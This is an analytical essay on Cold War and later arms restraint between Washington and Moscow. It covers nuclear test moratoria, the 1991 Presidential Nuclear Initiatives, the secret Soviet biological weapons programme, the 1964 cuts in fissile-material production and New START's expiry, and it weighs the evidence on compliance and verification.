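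The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists like these considerable credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of contacts between Soviet and Western experts. He argues that outsiders struggled to reach decision-makers in the centralised Soviet system but could have great influence once they did. Yevgeny Velikhov, who led the project for the Soviet Academy, advised Gorbachev directly. In the United States, scientists could talk to many more officials and legislators, but no single contact could change the policy. That fits what happened in 1986, when Moscow admitted foreign instruments within weeks and Washington held up visas for months.

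Amramina and Pilipenko, colleagues of the Soviet participants, go further in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project. They conclude that it helped to get official talks moving by showing that the accusations of Soviet violations were mistaken. It probably did help, but it could not have won over an administration that wanted to keep testing even with perfect verification.

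### From the moratorium to the test ban

Official talks began while the moratorium was in force. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to start full negotiations on testing by December. Each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. In the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions finally entered into force in December 1990.

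Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to this by reviving the subject of limits on testing, and the timing fits. But Reagan had proposed visits to test sites in September 1984, almost a year before the moratorium. The treaties also let both countries keep testing. The joint experiment was therefore much closer to what Reagan had offered than to what Gorbachev had wanted.

The moratorium may have done more for trust. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Soviet persistence despite American refusal began to reduce Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public and US allies, but among only a few Reagan officials. This effect is hard to separate from the effects of Gorbachev's other actions, such as signing a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated a whole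 class of missiles and allowed inspectors on Soviet soil.

The link to the next Soviet halt is weaker still. On 5 October 1991, in the same speech that answered Bush's weapon withdrawals, Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on testing. By then he was giving up very little. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, dates the last test at Semipalatinsk to November 1989. The Soviet Union tested once more, at Novaya Zemlya in October 1990, and Russia has not openly tested since. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1991, after two years of protests by a popular movement against testing.

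This time the United States followed, although Congress had to impose the pause on the president. France had announced its own pause in April 1992. That autumn, Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, mainly for safety, before October 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restrictions but signed the spending bill that contained them.

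The law's final condition was a form of reciprocal restraint, which the Russian and French pauses made easier to argue for. The 1986 House vote had also shown that a moratorium could win a majority. But by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had much less need for new warheads, so Congress might have acted even without the Soviet moratorium of 1985.

President Bill Clinton extended the American halt in July 1993. He extended it again even after China tested that October, so the United States never used the 15 tests that the law allowed. The extensions gave negotiators time. Talks on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, but Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls that China and France strained the talks by insisting on more tests. France carried out its last test in January 1996, and China carried out its last that July.

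The Geneva talks ended in August without the required unanimity because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, and Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) two weeks later. Restraint did come before a treaty in the 1990s, but it was mutual, unlike the Soviet moratorium of 1985–87, which was at most a distant contributor to the treaty.

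### The test moratoria in 2026

The CTBT, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small, is still not in force because nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications and reports that Moscow blames Washington for the deadlock. The major powers have signed the treaty but still depend on voluntary restraint. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and North Korea last did so in 2017.

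President Donald Trump put the American moratorium in doubt in late October 2025, when he ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests. It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

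Losey (2025) interviewed experts for Defense News who agreed that full American tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it has the most data and arguably the most to lose if everyone starts again. This helps to explain why the moratorium has lasted so long without a treaty in force, but it also gives countries with less data a reason to resume testing.

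In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site. The United States also repeated an older charge that Russia had tested in secret. A global network of monitoring stations already operates under the CTBT, but Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the data on the 2020 event as inconclusive. By the 1959 formula, a ten-ton explosion would produce a signal of only about magnitude 2.6. On-site inspections could help settle the question, but they won't be available until the treaty takes effect.

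Governments have been looking for other ways to check for nuclear tests. On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five major nuclear powers on detecting tests of any size. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off a non-nuclear underground explosion in Nevada to improve detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). The United States was also holding quiet talks with China. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes press reports that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's test sites and laboratories. Chinese officials denied having proposed such visits.

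The diplomacy has not gone smoothly. In October the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting nuclear arsenals. By early December, more than a year after Trump's order, the United States had not announced a nuclear explosion.

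## How did Washington and Moscow withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty in 1991?

Moscow stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but Washington refused to follow. Washington made the first move in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered American forces on 27 September to give up most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Eight days later, on 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. Both sides added to their pledges in January 1992. Corin estimates in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that these pledges, known as the PNIs, took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service.

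The presidents could move quickly because each gave orders only to his own forces, without exchanging figures, agreeing on definitions or allowing inspections. The weapons left the ships and forward bases, mostly within a year. But the two governments later disagreed about whether Russia had destroyed all the warheads it had promised to, and probably nobody outside Russia can find out.

### Battlefield weapons and a failed coup

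Most of the pledges concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield. Strategic weapons, by contrast, can reach the rival's homeland from thousands of kilometres away. The tactical arsenals of 1991 included artillery shells, land mines, torpedoes, anti-aircraft missiles and bombs for fighter aircraft. American planners wanted tactical weapons to offset the Soviet army, which most Western governments thought would win a conventional war in Europe. Soviet planners expected any use of nuclear weapons to lead to all-out nuclear war, and meant to use tactical weapons alongside strategic ones.

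On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced they had taken power. The coup failed within three days, but it left Washington unsure who had controlled the Soviet arsenal in the meantime. According to Corin, American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet force that operated long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was also starting to break up, and Russia and Ukraine had already asked for more control over the nuclear weapons on their territory. Tactical weapons worried American officials most, because they seemed the easiest to seize or steal.

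The danger was smaller than it looked, because the Soviet military had the same worry and by early 1991 had already moved its tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three still mattered a great deal, because 3,429 strategic warheads alone lay outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

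### Three weeks in September

Bush asked his advisers for new disarmament proposals in early September and announced the result three weeks later. They could work that fast because some of the ideas already existed. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had commissioned a study that recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and unreliable, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff under Paul Wolfowitz strongly opposed the recommendation. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. Bush's plan went further than either Powell's staff or Scowcroft had suggested.

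Bush rejected negotiation mainly because it would take too long. The START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nearly a decade, and by the time another treaty was ready there might be no Soviet government to sign it. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December, three months after Bush's speech. A treaty on tactical weapons would also have been harder to write than START. Negotiators could count long-range missiles and bombers, but they would have had to count nuclear artillery shells themselves, because the guns that fire them also fire ordinary shells.

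Very few people knew of the plan in advance. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes how letters outlining it reached selected heads of government and the NATO secretary-general on the morning of the announcement. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, which was still a Soviet republic. He asked for their reactions, but they had only hours to respond. This was abrupt for allies with American nuclear weapons on their soil, but the secrecy probably saved the plan from months of objections, including from Wolfowitz's staff.

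Moscow had short notice, but National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush therefore had good reason to expect a favourable answer, which most governments making a first move would not have.

### What each side pledged

The orders in Bush's speech covered American tactical weapons and the alert status of American bombers, and they took effect whatever Moscow did. Bush also named specific steps that he hoped the Soviet Union would take in return. Koch notes that Bush needed Soviet agreement for only two of his proposals, which were talks between the two governments and a treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Such missiles were especially destabilising because a rival could destroy several warheads with one hit, which gave both sides a reason to fire first.

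| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Additions, 28–29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Bring home and destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | Yeltsin: stop producing them as well |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove all from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove all from the same kinds of ships, submarines and aircraft; destroy some and store the rest | Yeltsin: destroy one-third |
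| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage; destroy some | Yeltsin: destroy half |
| Tactical weapons for other aircraft | Keep | No unconditional pledge | Yeltsin: destroy half |
| Long-range weapons | Take bombers off alert, along with the missiles due for retirement under START; cancel several new missile projects | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; keep 5,000 warheads under START instead of the permitted 6,000 | Bush: stop producing the B-2 bomber, the Peacekeeper missile and new warheads for submarine missiles. Yeltsin: stop producing existing long-range nuclear cruise missiles |

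The two sides' promises were similar but not equal. The Soviet Union had many nuclear anti-aircraft missiles and offered to cut them without a matching American cut. The United States kept its tactical bombs for aircraft, including those in Europe. Treaty negotiators would have had to agree on how many of one weapon to trade for another. Without a treaty, each president chose what to give up and judged for himself whether the other side had offered enough.

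### Withdrawn, stored or destroyed

The pledges mixed withdrawal, storage and destruction, and the two governments withdrew weapons much faster than they destroyed them. A navy can put a stored warhead back on a ship fairly quickly, but a dismantled one has to be rebuilt.

The American withdrawals took nine months. In *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, Bush (1992) announced on 2 July that every ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapon was back on American territory. By then the United States had no nuclear weapons left in South Korea, and those in Europe were all aircraft bombs, commonly estimated at 180. But the warheads Bush had promised to destroy were still only "scheduled for destruction".

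Moscow's withdrawals were harder to organise, because the state that had promised them disappeared within three months. In November 1991 the CIA doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his pledges and, according to a summary by the Center for History and New Media, expected him to seek American help. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus each promised to honour the Soviet commitments, and by the spring of 1992 all the tactical weapons were in Russia. Under the Nunn-Lugar Act, which Bush signed in December 1991, the United States also began paying to help secure the former Soviet arsenal. It is unusual for a country to pay for a rival's restraint, and the payments suggest that Washington strongly wanted these weapons under guard.

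The Princeton researcher Joshua Handler estimated what both countries had left ten years later, as Corin reports.

| Tactical warheads | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7,165 | 15,000–21,700 |
| 2001 | 1,670 | 3,590 |
| Reduction | 77% | 76–83% |

These cuts are very large, though not all of them came from the pledges, since both countries were already retiring old weapons. The other changes were easier to see from outside. Between 1985 and 2001, the United States cut its nuclear storage sites worldwide from 164 to 22. The number of its naval units certified to handle nuclear weapons fell from 200 to 38, so far fewer crews were trained to use any warhead brought back out of storage.

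### The quarrel over Russia's ground forces

In 2000 Russia told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently" implemented its initiatives and had removed its tactical weapons from surface ships and multi-purpose submarines. But in 2004 and 2006 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said publicly that Russia was falling short of its pledges.

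In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its pledges. It accepted that Russia had gathered its warheads at fewer sites and had probably reduced the stockpile as it said. It objected mainly that the Russian army still had nuclear warheads for its short-range missiles, although both Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate those warheads.

Most of the public evidence came from Russian officials. In 1999 Russian newspapers reported that the country's Security Council had approved a nuclear role for the Iskander, a new short-range missile. In 2003 the commander of the missile troops said they still trained for nuclear strikes. Two years later a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether his country would carry out all of its pledges. This is fairly strong evidence that Russia had changed its mind about the pledges, but it does not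 show how many warheads the army kept.

Russia's foreign ministry denied the charge in February 2018. It said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and moved the rest to central storage on its own territory, and that it still considered the PNIs relevant, though not legally binding. The figure is plausible, since the CIA had calculated in 1991 that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75% of the Soviet stockpile. But even a cut that large would not disprove the accusation, because Russia could still have kept some warheads for its army's missiles.

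The American position later became harder to follow. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* says a later official report found Russia in compliance with the PNIs. The U.S. Department of State (2023) replaced its compliance report's chapter on the pledges with a reference to a separate report for the Senate. The contents list of the department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) goes straight from New START to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty violation would normally lead to a formal complaint, but the two governments had not seriously discussed this dispute since the mid-2000s.

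Russia has since gone back on at least part of what it said in 2018, if Alexander Lukashenko, the president of its ally Belarus, is telling the truth. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites his claim that Russia has placed "several dozen" nuclear weapons in Belarus. All such weapons had left the country by the spring of 1992.

### Why nobody can settle it

Inspectors could not tell whether Russia had kept Yeltsin's promise to destroy half of its air-launched tactical weapons, even if it opened every storage site tomorrow and they counted 1,800 tactical warheads, because nobody outside Russia knows how many air-launched weapons it had in January 1992. Estimates of the whole Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from 15,000 to 21,700 warheads, a gap almost as large as the entire American tactical arsenal at the time. A 75% cut would have left 3,750 warheads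 by the lowest estimate and 5,425 by the highest.

American figures have gaps too. Bush promised to destroy all the warheads for the Lance, a short-range missile, a stated total of 850. But documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that the United States had dismantled 1,170 of them by the end of the 1997 fiscal year. It is reassuring that the country dismantled more than the stated total, but this means that even the more open side's baseline was wrong or covered only some of the warheads.

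If a country promises to keep none of a type of weapon, others can judge whether it has kept that promise without knowing how many it started with. A single nuclear warhead for an Iskander missile would show that Russia had broken its pledge on ground forces, provided both sides agreed that the pledge covered the Iskander. But the two sides made their pledges in speeches and never agreed on exactly which weapons they covered or what counted as eliminating one.

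The United States also has to judge compliance using its own intelligence. Satellites can photograph storage bunkers and missile brigades, but nearly all of Russia's tactical launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired many conventional Iskanders at Ukraine, so analysts can learn little about the army's nuclear stockpile from seeing one on its launcher.

Estimates of Russia's tactical stockpile remain uncertain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, put it at up to 2,000 warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1,794, up from the same team's estimate of 1,477 a year earlier. The team raised its estimate mainly to fit the new official total, not because it had discovered 300 more warheads. It also warns that public estimates rely heavily on the American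 military, which tends to prefer worst-case figures. Independent analysts can therefore do little to check Washington's accusations.

### How much depended on the circumstances of 1991

Sceptics argue that the two countries would have made these cuts anyway. The United States had already retired its nuclear demolition mines and several other tactical weapons before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian legislator and arms control expert, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons were becoming obsolete and Russia would have dismantled them regardless. The theory of costly signals implies that a rival learns little about a country's intentions when that country gives up weapons it no longer wants.

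The 1985 test moratorium supports the sceptics. In both 1985 and 1991, Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and one side publicly went first. But the United States refused to stop testing in 1985 because it still wanted to test, whereas in 1991 both militaries were glad to be rid of much of what their presidents gave up. The later history of the Iskander missile also supports them, since Russia's pledge on ground-launched weapons weakened once its army wanted such weapons again.

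But governments don't always give up weapons they no longer want. The Pentagon's policy staff fought to keep nuclear artillery even after the Joint Staff had called it largely useless, and Scowcroft had objected to the navy's weapons for years without getting them removed. Bush's announcement overrode that resistance in a day. It also gave Gorbachev political cover to make cuts that might have looked like surrender a month after a coup by his own hardliners. Without the PNIs, the two governments would probably still have withdrawn most of these weapons, but more slowly, and some might have remained in Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus when those countries became independent.

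In an ordinary arms race, each side worries that the other will secretly keep its weapons. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Washington worried more that Moscow would lose them, and much of the Soviet leadership shared that fear. Even a partial Soviet withdrawal helped the United States, because every warhead that reached a guarded depot in Russia left one fewer for someone to steal. The United States therefore had less need for the verification that had held up earlier talks.

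Bush was also taking only a limited military risk. In the address, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he said that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat. He made no cuts to America's missile submarines, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported the next day that one submarine could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour of launch.

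START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July 1991, also helped, although it had not yet entered into force. It limited the long-range weapons on which the balance between the two countries depended, so a mistake about nuclear artillery shells could not give either side a decisive advantage. It also set rules for counting warheads, so when Gorbachev promised to keep 5,000 instead of 6,000, both sides knew how to count them. The pledges on tactical weapons had no such rules, and those were the pledges the two governments later argued about.

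Washington and Moscow acted quickly mainly out of fear that control of the weapons would be lost, and they withdrew thousands in large part because their militaries cared little about keeping many of them. A country that tried the same method with a weapon both sides badly wanted, and without an existing treaty to build on, would have little reason to expect a reply in eight days.

### Compared with Osgood's rules

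The historian Raymond Garthoff described Bush's speech and Gorbachev's reply as the arms race in reverse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. Osgood had used almost the same phrase for GRIT three decades earlier, and Bush followed several of Osgood's rules. Bush presented the cuts as part of a general change of policy, kept a secure ability to retaliate, and promised to go ahead whatever Moscow did. Both sides took further steps the following January.

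Bush broke the rule that the first step should be small by starting with the largest. It worked, probably because the Soviet Union was in no position to take advantage. Small steps make sense when a government is unsure how its rival will react, but in 1991 the Soviet Union could have dissolved before a cautious series of them was complete.

Bush also told Moscow which steps he wanted in return, although Osgood had advised against being that specific. Being specific helped in this case, as Gorbachev's reply covered nearly the same weapons as Bush's speech. An open invitation might have brought concessions in some other field while the tactical weapons stayed in the republics.

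Osgood's advice to choose steps that are easy to verify would have ruled out much of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs), because satellites could see bombers come off alert but not warheads being moved from a ship's magazine to a bunker. The PNIs also do not test his rule about persisting when a rival does not respond, because Gorbachev responded quickly.

### A treaty for other weapons

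The PNIs led to formal agreements, but mostly on long-range weapons. Bush's proposal on missiles with multiple warheads became START II, which the two countries signed in January 1993 but never put into effect. In 2002, when several veterans of the 1991 decision were in office, including Powell and Wolfowitz, the United States again suggested cutting long-range warheads through parallel unilateral decisions. Russia insisted on a treaty, and the resulting Moscow Treaty made a target of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for each country legally binding but had few other provisions.

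No treaty has limited tactical nuclear weapons. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to discuss them as part of a START III treaty, but those consultations ended without result in 2000. By then, Washington had already brought home and scrapped most of its tactical weapons, so it had little left to trade. During the Cold War, the United States had wanted these weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces in Europe. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia now gives the same reason for refusing to limit its own, since NATO now has the stronger conventional forces.

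In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). By August the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give these weapons a larger role in American strategy, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

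## What happened when restraint was secretly broken or left to lapse?

The withdrawals of 1991 are well known partly because they went well. Other cases of restraint went worse. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. In 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced limits on their production of nuclear material, but no treaty followed. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits of the expiring New START treaty if the United States did the same, but the United States never formally committed to doing so.

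### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. Britain, meanwhile, proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to the US Congress, describes how American and Soviet negotiators then dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

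By the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme dated from 1928, so Nixon's decision to renounce such weapons did not create it. The expansion added genetic engineering, which scientists hoped would make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry.

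Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for a major war and could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

### Why Moscow did the opposite

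The Soviet documents on why the leadership approved the biological weapons programme are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) therefore relies heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme but weren't cleared to know the reasons. They gave much of the credit for the approval to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov reportedly believed that the leadership would pay for a weapon but not for new medicines. He argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well.

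Nixon's announcement should have weakened that argument, and it may have encouraged Soviet officers who already thought biological weapons were useless. But many Soviet officials did not believe the announcement, and the KGB told weapons scientists that American work was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that it was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because a tour of one site could not rule out that the research had moved to another.

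American agencies had also given Moscow false grounds for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, the CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

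It is uncertain how much harm this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas which suggests that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since a government already determined to cheat might still choose its weapons by what it thinks its rival has. Either way, part of Nixon's government was telling the Soviet Union that his restraint was fake when it was real, which shows why Osgood wanted a government to control its conciliatory policy as tightly as it would a war.

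Zilinskas also thinks it mattered that Soviet leaders expected to keep the programme secret. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and a large civilian industry provided cover. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where defection is hard to detect, Soviet leaders saw only a small chance of being caught, so the threat of losing American restraint did little to deter them.

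### From the Sverdlovsk outbreak to Yeltsin's admission

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. The first reports reached the West that October, through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts, now knowing what to look for, went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. In this material, some of which the United States had held for months, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

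In March 1980 American intelligence agencies concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk site still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that the agencies had long suspected the site, and that the State Department dissented. The department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing weapons.

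Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city. Their explanation persuaded some respected people, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and returning in 1993. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The investigators needed autopsy samples, weather records and the victims' whereabouts, which they could gather without entering the weapons plant. The Soviet government could have settled the matter in 1980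 without revealing any legitimate secret, so its refusal was a reason for suspicion.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In 1989, when the convention had been in force for 14 years, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's laboratories, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

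The two governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to shut the programme down. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Yet Bush went ahead with his tactical nuclear withdrawals that September. Proof of cheating on one weapon did not prevent reciprocal restraint on another, probably because Bush's cuts were safe even if Gorbachev lied again.

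Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted the truth to Bush privately in February 1992 and publicly that May. In September Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military biological facilities, but talks on how to arrange the visits had broken down by 1996. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia has again denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

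### Did the Soviet Union exploit American restraint?

The United States ended its biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed a promise to do the same, then spent two decades building weapons that its rivals did not know about and could not defend against. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of surprising rivals this way probably helped persuade the Soviet military to support the program.

But the United States had given up little that it needed. It still had its nuclear arsenal, and its government had decided that biological weapons were not militarily useful. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could deliver its biological weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska. Western Europe and China were within range, so America's allies faced more of the risk than America did.

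The United States also probably could not have prevented the Soviet expansion by keeping its own programme. Ovchinnikov and his allies justified the Soviet programme by pointing to American research, and a real American programme would have strengthened their case. So although the Soviet Union can fairly be said to have exploited American restraint, that is a poor argument that Nixon should have decided differently.

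Nixon's decision also helped produce a norm, though a weaker one than it seemed in 1972. The norm did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it forced Moscow to hide it, and Zilinskas points out that a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. It also gave Washington and London legal grounds to demand that the programme end.

The second reading, that the United States gave up little and gained a norm, is thus closer to the truth, but mainly because nuclear weapons protected the United States from the consequences of being deceived. A country that gave up its main source of security on the same terms would have been in serious danger. The convention did not provide that protection. It was legally binding, but without inspections it proved as easy to cheat on as an informal promise.

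### The cuts in nuclear material in 1964

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would reduce its production of enriched uranium over four years. He said the cuts, including earlier reductions, came to 20% for plutonium and 40% for enriched uranium, according to the Office of the Historian. Nikita Khrushchev made a parallel announcement in Moscow the same day.

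Johnson had proposed the joint announcement privately on 9 March, and his advisers worried when Khrushchev took more than five weeks to reply. In the *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors. He also promised some reduction in uranium but gave no figure, saying that it would depend on how much material all the NATO countries produced and that he did not know France's plans. Without a figure, nobody could have judged whether he kept that promise.

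Britain's contribution was even less demanding. Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home told Parliament the next day that Britain had already cut its supplies to the minimum its nuclear force needed and was gradually ending military plutonium production. When the Liberal leader, Jo Grimond, asked about policing, Douglas-Home replied that the arrangement suited everybody, "so nobody will be tempted to break it" (Hansard (1964)).

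He was probably right, because the material was surplus. Johnson himself called it "unneeded" three days after his announcement. Burr (2010) notes in *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents, that by 1960 the United States was producing enough fissile material for more than 7,000 weapons a year, compared with about 140 in 1950–51. A 40% cut from a rate near that would still leave enough for thousands of weapons a year.

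Khrushchev admitted this was "not a disarmament measure" but hoped the two countries could use the method again. He suggested that if the United States withdrew some of its permanent forces from West Germany, he would withdraw some of his from East Germany. Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, presented the cuts as one of the first steps towards disarmament. But Khrushchev lost power that October, and no treaty on fissile material followed.

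The obstacle was older than the 1964 cuts. As with nuclear tests, the side that was behind did not want to make the gap permanent. American governments had been proposing a cutoff, a complete end to producing fissile material for weapons, since the 1950s. In 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, thought the United States had ten times as much of this material as the Soviet Union, a lead that a cutoff would have locked in. Burr quotes a Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, asking why Moscow should accept a cutoff when the Americans had been producing for five years longer.

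A cutoff would also have needed far more inspection than the Soviet Union was likely to allow. An American study from 1960 estimated that one uranium plant in Tennessee would need nearly 370 people to provide reasonable grounds for suspecting the diversion of 0.5% of its output. A worldwide system would have needed 13,000 people by 1968. American support weakened too. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the country could accept a verified cutoff, but by the end of the decade they were no longer sure the United States would have enough material.

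The 1964 cuts did nothing to solve these problems because each country had chosen an amount it could easily spare. The method worked better after the Cold War. The United States had stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and in 1992 Bush announced that it would produce no more fissile material for weapons. Britain, France, Russia and China each announced or began to observe a similar moratorium during the 1990s. When Burr wrote in 2010, Pakistan was blocking talks on a treaty because it wanted time to catch up with India.

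### Keeping to New START after it expired

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025, with the treaty due to expire on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did too. In October, President Trump told reporters the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government did not commit to it.

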